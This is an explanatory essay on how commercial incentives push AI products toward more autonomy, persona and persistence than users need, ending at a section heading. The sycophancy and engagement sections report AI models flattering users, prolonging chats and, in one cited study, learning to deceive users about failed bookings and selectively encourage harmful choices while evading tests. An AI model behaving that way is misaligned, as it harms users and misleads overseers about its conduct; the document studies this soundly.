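# Commercial incentives that push AI products toward more agency than users need

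## What agency in an AI product is, and when there is too much of it

The agency of an AI product is the extent to which it acts on its own, behaves like a person and maintains continuity between uses. A translation box on a web page has almost none. A chatbot has a great deal if it uses a first name, stores last month's conversation, books a restaurant without checking with the user and texts the next morning to ask how dinner went. The firm that makes the product decides most of this. It earns money when people subscribe and keep using the product, and it competes with other firms for users, so its reasons for adding agency may differ from users' reasons for wanting it. Critics think these pressures lead firms to supply more agency than users need. One reply is that many users want capable agents and pay for them. Resolving this disagreement requires defining both "agency" and "need".

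Agency has three parts. *Autonomy* is how far a product chooses and carries out steps without asking the user. *Persona* is the human-like character it presents, including its name, warmth, voice and claims of feeling. *Persistence* is how far it carries on between sessions, through memory, background work and messages the user did not ask for. A product can have one of these with little or none of the others. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own path around the room, but it has almost no persona and doesn't save its map from one day to the next. A doll that says "I love you" when a child squeezes it has only persona. A calendar app stores ten years of appointments but makes no choices about them.

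ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has separate controls for autonomy, persona and persistence. According to OpenAI, users can pick an agent mode from a menu, and the software then works through websites and forms, usually for 5 to 30 minutes, with pauses for confirmation. Users can also adjust the chatbot's warmth. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the low setting as the "same response length and completeness" in a more neutral tone. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a switch for memory and a temporary chat that can run without any stored information about the user.

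Persona is even easier to separate from agency. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an experiment on decision-support chatbots, varied the picture, name and speaking style independently, so a chatbot could have a human photograph and the name "bot#156". *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) made a chatbot more or less human-like by changing only its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. But chatbots also talk about autonomy. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) sorts 17 human-like behaviours into five groups, one of which is "exercising autonomy and agency". Talk of this kind counts as persona, because a chatbot can produce the words "I've decided" with no power to do anything.

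### Autonomy as a design choice

It is tempting to think that autonomy simply arrives with capability, and that a better model will naturally do more alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that it does not have to. An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools toward a goal over several steps, and they define its autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. Hold the model, the tools and the working environment fixed, and the developer still has to decide when the software stops and asks. A strong agent that must consult the user before every action has low autonomy. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has a lot. (They keep the word "agency" for something narrower than the umbrella sense used above, roughly the capacity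 to act that an agent's tools give it.)

They illustrate the point with an imagined agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. In each version of the example, the agent is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes.

| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | Control the user must have | Examples, June 2025 |
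|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | Approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some tasks, and both work in parallel | Taking over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue | Ways to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
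| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a password, an obstacle or a consequential step | Choosing which actions need approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The levels are less evenly spaced than their numbering suggests. A collaborator can take over the work and fix it, while a consultant may only be able to send comments. The agent asks a consultant open questions, such as what the report should look like, but shows an approver a format it has already picked and asks for approval. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve. They also think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in sealed test environments and for work so complex that human intervention makes it worse.

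*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. It put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at levels 4 and 5. One browser agent, Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. A single product could range from level 1 in ordinary chat to levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode, so a level describes a mode rather than a whole product. Users may not anticipate which requests will set off real actions.

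An AI product's autonomy can change independently of its capability, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a fairly clear example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would rely on an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. This raised autonomy by changing a setting, not the model. Earlier usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also suggest that the two can change separately. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model.

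But the same study describes autonomy in use as a joint product of the model, which sometimes stops to ask, the user, who learns when to let it run, and the product's design, rather than the developer's decision alone. The developer seems to set a starting point and a range, and users move within that range. Capability also sets an upper limit. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, rate what a system can do and then decide separately what it may do, up to the limit set by its capability rating.

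Capability also affects the autonomy measurement that Feng and colleagues propose for certificates stating an agent's maximum level. An examiner runs the agent with no help, then adds help until it passes, so a better model can earn a higher level with no change to the design. A measured "autonomy level" may therefore partly be a capability score, though this problem looks fixable and doesn't affect the main argument.

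### A pharmacy refill, built three ways

Suppose a pharmacy wants patients to reorder repeat prescriptions online. The simplest version is a form where the patient types a prescription number, picks a branch and presses send. The form has no autonomy or persona, and nothing persists between uses except the pharmacy's ordinary records. The likely errors are the patient's own, such as mistyping the number, picking the wrong branch or forgetting to order a refill.

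A chatbot could replace the form and draft the request. The patient writes "I'm nearly out of my blood pressure tablets", the software finds the prescription and fills in the order, and the patient checks it and presses send. This is an improvement for someone who can't find the number on the box. But the chatbot can also produce a wrong draft that looks right, which the form could not. A patient on two blood pressure drugs may get a draft for the wrong one and send it in a hurry. As with the form, the request goes out only when the patient sends it.

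The full version is an agent called Dot, which keeps a record of each patient's medicines, orders more when supplies should be running low, charges the card on file and sends friendly texts. Patients no longer forget refills, which could be worth a lot to someone with eight prescriptions.

An autonomous agent can take actions the patient never sees. AARP recounts that when a Washington Post columnist tried OpenAI's Operator, the agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Dot could make a similar mistake by ordering a drug that the doctor stopped last week. How bad that is depends on whether anyone can undo it, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the action itself, regardless of who approved it. The pharmacy can cancel an order until the parcel leaves, so if Dot asks for confirmation only once, it should ask just before then.

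Persistence also causes errors when stored information is out of date. Suppose the doctor halves a dose and the patient tells Dot, but the order still goes out at the old strength because that matches two years of records. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports a study of this kind of conflict with 360 participants. They wrote a letter supporting an investment with an AI assistant, later withdrew their money, and told the assistant to write a cancellation. One group of 60 received a letter that announced a suspension instead. Three quarters of them sent it, including 11 people who reported cancellation as their final intent.

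Yang scripted the assistant's replies in that experiment, so the 75% reflects what people let through, not how often real models make the switch. A companion test on five real models comes closer to measuring that. They wrote the requested message every time (130 of 130) when the request came with no history, but in 153 of 225 runs after ten rounds of conversation that leaned the other way. That history was all within a single conversation, so applying the result to months of stored memory is an extrapolation.

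The added effect of a persona is harder to determine. A cheerful "All sorted!" might make the patient less likely to check the order. The patient might also mention dizziness to Dot and never tell the pharmacist. Both effects are guesses that need to be tested by experiment.

Most of Dot's advantage over the form comes from keeping a record of when the tablets run out. Adding a text reminder to the form would supply that without a name or the power to place orders. This would be a minimal-agency design, one with only as much autonomy, persona and persistence as the task needs. But a patient who can't reliably act on a reminder may need the automatic orders, in which case the task requires that autonomy.

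### Three tests of need

"More than users need" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The *task test* is to find the lowest setting of each part at which the product still does the job properly. Security engineers use a version of it in the rule of least agency, which is to give an AI agent only the autonomy its task requires. The test is fairly objective once everyone agrees on what the task is, but that can be hard to agree on. In a companion app, whose main use is an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot, a persona is arguably what the customer is buying.

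The *choice test* is based on what informed users pick when they can switch freely. It allows for differences between people, and researchers can ask about their preferences using tools such as the Human Agency Scale, which grades how much human involvement a task should have. The test fails when people don't know what a setting does, never change the default, or would lose years of stored history by leaving.

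Under the *outcome test*, a product has too much agency if a version with less would leave users better off afterwards, in health, money, skill or whatever else is at stake. This is probably what most critics care about. The test is the hardest to run, because someone has to follow users over time and decide what "better off" means.

The tests can give different results for the same product. Feng and colleagues mention language practice, where doing the work yourself builds a skill that a full translation does not. For example, a man learning Spanish might have to write to his landlord. If the task is to produce a correct letter, a tool that translates the whole thing passes the task test. It also passes the choice test, because he knows what he is giving up and picks the translation anyway. But a year later he still can't write a letter in Spanish, and a tool that made him attempt the first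 draft would have served him better. If the task is described as learning Spanish instead, the translation tool fails the task test.

The outcome test can also require *more* agency than people choose. A patient who finds refill reminders annoying may switch them off and then miss a week of tablets. Because a product can pass one test and fail another, the following sections name the test that each piece of evidence meets.

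### What firms measure

Firms mostly watch other numbers. *Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured in time, messages or sessions. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given time. For example, if 300 of 1,000 new users use the product a month after signing up, one-month retention is 30%. *Daily active users* is the number of different people who use a product on a given day. To find out whether a change affects any of these, a firm runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do.

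The pharmacy form would score very badly on most of these measures, because a satisfied patient uses it for two minutes a month. Dot, with its texts and small talk, would score well even if patients ended up with the same tablets. Retention comes closest to one of the tests of need, the choice test, but only where users understand the product and can leave easily. An A/B test can use either kind of measure. A pharmacy could use one to count missed doses, which would be evidence on the outcome test, or to count messages.

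Heavy use of a feature is weak evidence that people value it unless they could easily have done without it. OpenAI gave a small example of the usual inference from use to value in 2026, when it retired Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that delivered daily updates, and pointed users to tasks they schedule themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* cites "strong engagement with tasks" as "showing that people value having a dedicated place for proactive work". They may well value it, and the change gave users more control over what arrives.

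## Why a firm's best level of agency can exceed the user's

Even a firm that knows exactly how much agency serves its users best has an incentive to build more if some of its income from agency doesn't depend on how well users do. A small model illustrates this, though its numbers are arbitrary and it combines autonomy, persona and persistence into a single quantity.

Call that quantity a. The pharmacy's refill form would sit near 0 on the scale, and Dot, the agent that orders tablets and sends friendly texts, would sit much higher. The value a user gets is

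V(a) = 10a − a²

The first term is the help that agency provides, and the second is the trouble it causes, such as wrong orders, interruptions and work that someone has to check. As in the outcome test, value is how much better off the user ends up. It peaks at 25 when a = 5 and falls back to zero at a = 10.

The firm chooses a to maximise

sV(a) + (k − c)a

where s is how far its income follows user value, k is its extra gain from each unit of agency (whether or not that unit helps anyone), and c is the extra cost of each unit, mostly computing. The slope of this expression is s(10 − 2a) + k − c. It falls steadily as a rises, so profit is highest where the slope reaches zero:

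a = 5 + (k − c)/(2s)

The firm therefore picks the user's best level only when k equals c.

| Case | s | k | c | Firm's choice of a | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gain, no extra cost | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Costly computing | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Income follows value closely | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 24.75 |
| Income barely follows value | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A firm can easily overshoot the user's best level because the value curve is flat at the top. When agency rises from 5 to 5.1, the user loses only 0.01, while the extra gain brings the firm 0.2. The user's loss grows as the firm adds more agency. At 7, the firm's profit is 2 points higher than at 5, and the user has lost 4.

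In a real product, each part of agency would have its own k and c. A warm tone adds almost nothing to computing costs, while an agent that works alone for an hour can be expensive to run. If the extra gains were similar, then under the model, the excess would be larger in persona than in autonomy.

### Where the extra gain comes from

Advertising is the obvious source. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, cite OpenAI's report that by 31 August 2026 ads in ChatGPT were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. They model a single firm that sets the answer quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Ads make the service less useful, because a sponsored suggestion may suit the user less well and because people hold back private details. But better answers also make the ads worth more, since software that interprets a request correctly can match an ad to it,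 and this extra return works like k.

In their model, though, a firm can't provide too much capability, because users always want better answers. k can also benefit users, because ad income can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a firm that sold only subscriptions. In some settings, consumers as a whole do best when ads are moderately limited rather than banned.

A firm that cares about future income may also restrain itself. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI search tools where ad-free answers increase later use and repeated ads drive people away. Under the paper's assumptions, the most profitable choice is also the best for welfare, except where the options earn nearly the same. Both papers are about advertising and answers, so applying them to a chatbot's warmth or unprompted messages is an extrapolation.

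Subscriptions don't bring k to zero either. Companion apps sell subscriptions and in-app purchases as well as ads, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) links their revenue directly to engagement. According to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), companies also use what users confide to refine the model, which then gets users to confide more.

In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues give more specific examples for persona. They interviewed people in romantic relationships with chatbots, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and held test conversations on Character.AI, a service with chatbot characters. They describe seven patterns, including picking arguments, asking the user for care and ending each reply with an offer to continue, and match each with a way to make money from it. One user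 complained that arguments used up the free message allowance "really quickly", after which the user had to pay to continue. A shop selling virtual gifts could similarly make money from users' sympathy for a needy chatbot.

The chat logs are decent evidence that chatbots behave this way but much weaker evidence of why, because a chatbot could learn to cling from its training text without anyone at the firm intending it. Whether anyone intended it may make no difference to the firm's income.

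A firm's best level of autonomy depends heavily on how it charges. Developers often pay for AI models by the token, a small piece of text. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this pricing creates a potential moral hazard, in which the seller can profit from choices the buyer can't see. An agent that takes twenty steps when five would be enough sells more tokens, so k exceeds c whenever the seller makes a profit on each token. Under a flat monthly fee, the fifteen extra steps only add to the firm's costs.

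### Buyers who want more before they use it

Even a firm that earns nothing from advertising or token sales can give its product more agency than users need if customers misjudge what they will like. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies of how people choose between simple and elaborate products. Undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News, judged digital media players.

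In the first study, students expected a player with more features to do more and be harder to use, but they still preferred it. In the second, they designed their own player, and most gave it many features. The third compared ratings of players with few, some or many features before and after use. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Feature Fatigue*, capability mattered more before use and ease of use mattered more afterwards, for both experts and novices.

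The best-known numbers appear in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), a press release from the researchers' own university. It reports that 66% of participants preferred the player with the most features before use, while 56% preferred a simpler one after use. The figures come from different studies, so they don't show how the same people's preferences changed. The 56% is also a modest majority, and many people who had tried the elaborate player did not want a simpler one.

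Thompson and her colleagues also built a mathematical model of the firm's decision. In the model, a firm that chooses the number of features that will attract the most first-time buyers includes too many, which may make its customers less valuable over time.

The small model above can include the same mistake. Suppose buyers expect a value of 14a − a², when the true value is 10a − a². The value they expect peaks at a = 7. If a firm has s = 0.5, no extra gain of its own, and income that follows what buyers expect, it maximises 0.5(14a − a²), which equals 0.5V(a) + 2a. This is the first case in the table. The buyers' optimism has the same effect as k = 2, so no one could tell from the finished product alone whether the firm had exploited its customers or given them what they asked for.

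This result bears on the choice test because the same people can choose differently before and after they know the product. It is less clear whether the result holds for AI agents. A media player needs a button or menu for every feature, but a chatbot can offer fifty abilities through one text box. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the difficulty of using all those controls may be uncertainty about what the software will do with a request. Later research on "feature creep" suggests that variety matters too. *Marketers Can Manage 'Feature Creep'*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that participants judging smart home systems with many features rated ease of use at 3.56 when the features were unlike each other and 4.13 when they were very similar. An assistant that writes letters, buys groceries and asks about your day has features that are very unlike each other.

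### Users who use more of what serves them less

Experience should correct a buyer's optimism, but it may not help when people keep doing something they would rather do less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study this problem with a model of an online feed. They assume the platform wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

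A user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and with probability p it goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also uses up time worth W, which they usually set to 1. The user's expected gain from a session is

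(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items the user went on to consume anyway. Raising p makes the session longer and the user worse off. The following numbers use v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Gain to the user |
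|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero, for any values of v and q at which the user would visit at all. A firm raising p through A/B tests would see engagement improve steadily until p reached 0.8, then lose the user abruptly. The researchers use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey".

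Moreishness can benefit the user if more gripping items are also better. If v = 3 + 2p, for example, the user does best at p = 0.5, with a gain of 5. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.88, where the gain is back to zero. Engagement therefore rises with the user's gain only up to p = 0.5, and session length alone doesn't show where that point is.

A product can also overshoot without being moreish. Content can hold people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Chatbots can do this too. Hiniker's team found that general-purpose chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT often praised a question, answered it and then offered more. The offer is sometimes useful, but a person who needs four exchanges to get what one could have supplied looks like a more engaged user.

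The model fits persona and persistence better than autonomy. A feed can move to the next video by itself, while a chatbot usually waits for the user to type, so the chatbot's p may be lower unless it asks a question or sends a message. An agent that spends an hour filling in forms takes almost none of the user's time, so session length hardly measures its work.

Kleinberg and colleagues also say that engagement works well as a target when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They suggest surveying users after sessions to see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. These surveys would provide direct evidence on the outcome test, and a chatbot firm could run them cheaply.

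### Social media as a collective trap

People may also use a product because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The answers had real consequences because the researchers could later make a student a random offer, which took effect only if the student's answers showed they would accept it.

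The researchers asked the question in three ways. In the first, everyone else stayed on the platform. In the second, the other participating students at the university would also get a request to deactivate. In the third, the choice covered all participating students at once, and each student could either demand payment for the shutdown or offer to pay for it. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university.

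The group's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives updated figures. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram. If others were asked to leave too, the amounts fell to $39 and $37. Users would *pay* an average of $24 to have TikTok shut down for everyone, including themselves, and $6 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence.

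So most users, deciding individually, choose to use the product, but many would still prefer a world without it. Among students who kept using a platform they wished didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason. Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so they did not simply dislike apps in general.

Which platform is the stronger trap depends on the question. Judged by the payments, it is TikTok, but when the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% said yes for Instagram and only 33% for TikTok. Participants also had to share their account names. In the 2023 version, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed, and those who refused may value the platforms differently.

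Suppose two friends each get −1 if both use an app and 0 if neither does. If only one uses it, the one left out gets −3. Once both are on the app, neither will quit on their own, because −3 is worse than −1, even though both would be better off without it. Bursztyn and colleagues show that this kind of trap can arise only if the product makes non-users worse off.

Most chatbots probably don't meet that condition. If your neighbour talks to a companion app every evening, you lose nothing by not having one. The condition could hold where people compete, for example if students without an AI agent fall behind classmates who have one, or where friends share a chatbot in a group chat. These cases are conjectures, and the $24 and $6 figures don't measure their size.

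A related incentive carries over more easily to AI products. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can raise demand for its product by making it worse to go without, even if the product doesn't improve. Donaldson (2026) uses the same research in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* to support the point that platforms can keep people without addicting them, as long as leaving feels worse than staying. A chatbot can keep a user this way without any network, if leaving means losing months of stored memory or a character the user has grown fond of.

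### When the firm has no reason to overshoot

By choosing 7 instead of 5, the firm in the small model gained 2 points and the user lost 4. A user who understood this could offer the firm 3 points to choose 5, and both would be better off. Customers who pay for results and can judge them make something like this bargain. A company that buys software to process invoices can count the errors and has little reason to pay for small talk.

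Users may be better judges than critics assume. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Some people consulted a normal chatbot, some consulted a more sycophantic version, and some had no chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot flatters or agrees with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. People rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, but the evidence for this difference was statistically weak. The researchers found no clear trend towards more sycophancy among 54 other models from eight companies.

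This is evidence against a large k for flattery, at least when people want help with a decision. The normal chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level users like best. The experiment measured reactions soon after each task, so it can't show the effects of talking to the same character for six months.

Easy switching makes s larger, because users who get less value buy from a competitor. With s = 2, the firm in the table exceeds the user's best level by only half a point. But switching helps only when people compare products they have used. Rivals competing for first-time buyers may add features for the reason Thompson and her colleagues found.

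The cost of computing also limits agency, though more crudely. A service like Character.AI pays for computing on every message, so longer conversations cost it more. If c rises from 0 to 2 in the first case, the firm stops at exactly 5, the user's best level. If c is 3, it supplies too little. Cheaper computing therefore helps users as c falls from 3 to 2, then harms them as it falls further. Ji and colleagues reach a more favourable result for users on partly ad-supported plans, who get better answers and fewer ads as computing gets cheaper. Their result differs because users in their model always benefit from higher quality.

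Reputation affects a firm through its future sales, and in the feature fatigue model, the best number of features for the firm falls as it gives more weight to those sales. *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, CBS News' summary of the researchers' follow-up article, describes how overloaded customers return the product, switch to a competitor and complain to other people. To react this way, customers have to notice the problem and know what caused it. A customer whose agent buys $31 worth of eggs will complain the same day, but someone who has slowly lost the habit of writing their own letters may never connect this with the product.

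## How measuring return visits makes chatbots act more like friends

If a firm builds many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one users return to most often, that version can be friendlier than anyone at the firm intended. The best-documented case is ChatGPT in 2025.

### How OpenAI chooses a version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT:

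1. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal answers.
2. The model writes answers to many prompts. "Reward signals" score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
3. Engineers combine changes that looked good separately into a candidate. They test it on mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and experienced staff talk to it in what the company calls a "vibe check".
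4. A small number of users try the candidate in an A/B test. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product.
5. The company weighs the results and decides whether to release the candidate.

Users' reactions count twice, once in training and once in the A/B test. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to praise, training makes praise more common, and the A/B test may then favour the candidate model that praises most.

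The order of the tests could make this worse. Only candidates with high scores for intelligence and safety reach the A/B test, so the finalists are probably similar in ability, and much of the remaining difference in return rates could come from tone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving one more percentage point of users' problems brings back 1 extra user in 1,000 the next day, while a warmer tone brings back 10. A warmer candidate that solves 2 points fewer problems would still bring back 8 more users in 1,000. A firm that looked only at the total would not know whether the increase came from tone or from solving more problems.

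For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

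### What earlier experiments had found

Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already openly trained for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a second model built to predict whether a reply would hold the user's interest. Its training labels came from users' behaviour instead of paid judges. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user sent at least one more message and a 0 if the conversation ended there. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed only the one with the highest predicted score.

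In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The 30% is relative, so it would take one-month retention from, say, 10% to 13%. The gain in conversation length grew steadily with the amount of training data, which suggests a firm with more users can get better at this than one with fewer.

Under the simplest label, a reply that resolves the user's question counts as a failure, just as the pharmacy's quick refill form would score badly on engagement. This matters less on Chai, where people come to be entertained and may want a longer conversation.

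Long conversations and frequent visits don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest sessions started fewer of them, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is a correlation across users, whereas Chai assigned its users at random, so both findings can be right. But a firm that wants people to return every day may build a different chatbot from a firm that wants them to stay for an hour.

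Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from approval alone. They had other language models play the users of a small, safety-trained model and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, agreeing with extreme political opinions, and reporting that failed bookings had gone through.

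In one version, only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the customer out of travelling.

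All the users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in products. It also shows why an A/B test could miss the problem. If a change harms 2% of users and pleases the rest, the average will look good.

### The April 2025 update

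For its April update, OpenAI made many versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and tested a handful on users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. The team thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Model Behavior had itself spent years making the chatbot sound less like a cautious robot and more like an empathetic friend. So some of the friendliness was deliberate, but the version that did better in the A/B test was friendlier than the designers wanted.

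Users began complaining at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday. That version, GG, dated from late March and was less sycophantic, but it still left hundreds of millions of people with a somewhat flattering chatbot. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

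OpenAI explained the error twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use changes over time. It called the restored version "more balanced", which is true only by comparison with HH. On 2 May it gave a more specific account. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but managers released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

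The two accounts disagree about the warning. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style, which is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy. But in both accounts, staff noticed something wrong with the persona, and the company gave good numbers more weight than their judgement.

The flattery seems to have come from training on ratings, and probably not from return visits. The return rate then gave OpenAI a reason to release the flattering model.

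The same kind of training had shaped GPT-4o from the start. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI used head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. One person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that overusing the comparisons could make the model unsafe.

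This counts against the idea that people came back only because the model had become more capable, but it doesn't prove they came back for flattery. A clearer email or a quicker answer would also win comparisons without raising a science score.

### A cooler model, a protest and a "Code Orange"

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

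In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. (In the spring, the company had used the same alarm to put more resources into *fixing* sycophancy.)

A firm can meet a target for daily users without attracting anyone new. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot on half of all days, which makes 500 daily users on average. The firm can reach 525 by finding 50 more people like them, or by getting the same 1,000 to come back on 52.5% of days. They might come back more often because the chatbot is more useful or because it is more clingy, and the count of daily users would be the same either way.

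That month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company made its chatbot warmer again. Customers could now pick a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This is an improvement under the choice test, at least for people who change the default.

A "code red" followed in December, as Google gained ground. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT. In the memo, he asked for more speed, reliability and personalisation. He also called for "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low reposted. That means relying more on the kind of feedback that had gone wrong in April. OpenAI responded that it had adjusted its training to keep this feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review.

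OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company credited the protest with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer API, where the model was still available. OpenAI has kept adjusting the persona since then. Its release notes describe GPT-5.3 Instant as an update to tone, relevance and conversational flow that "directly reflects user feedback".

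### Whether the protest showed need or attachment

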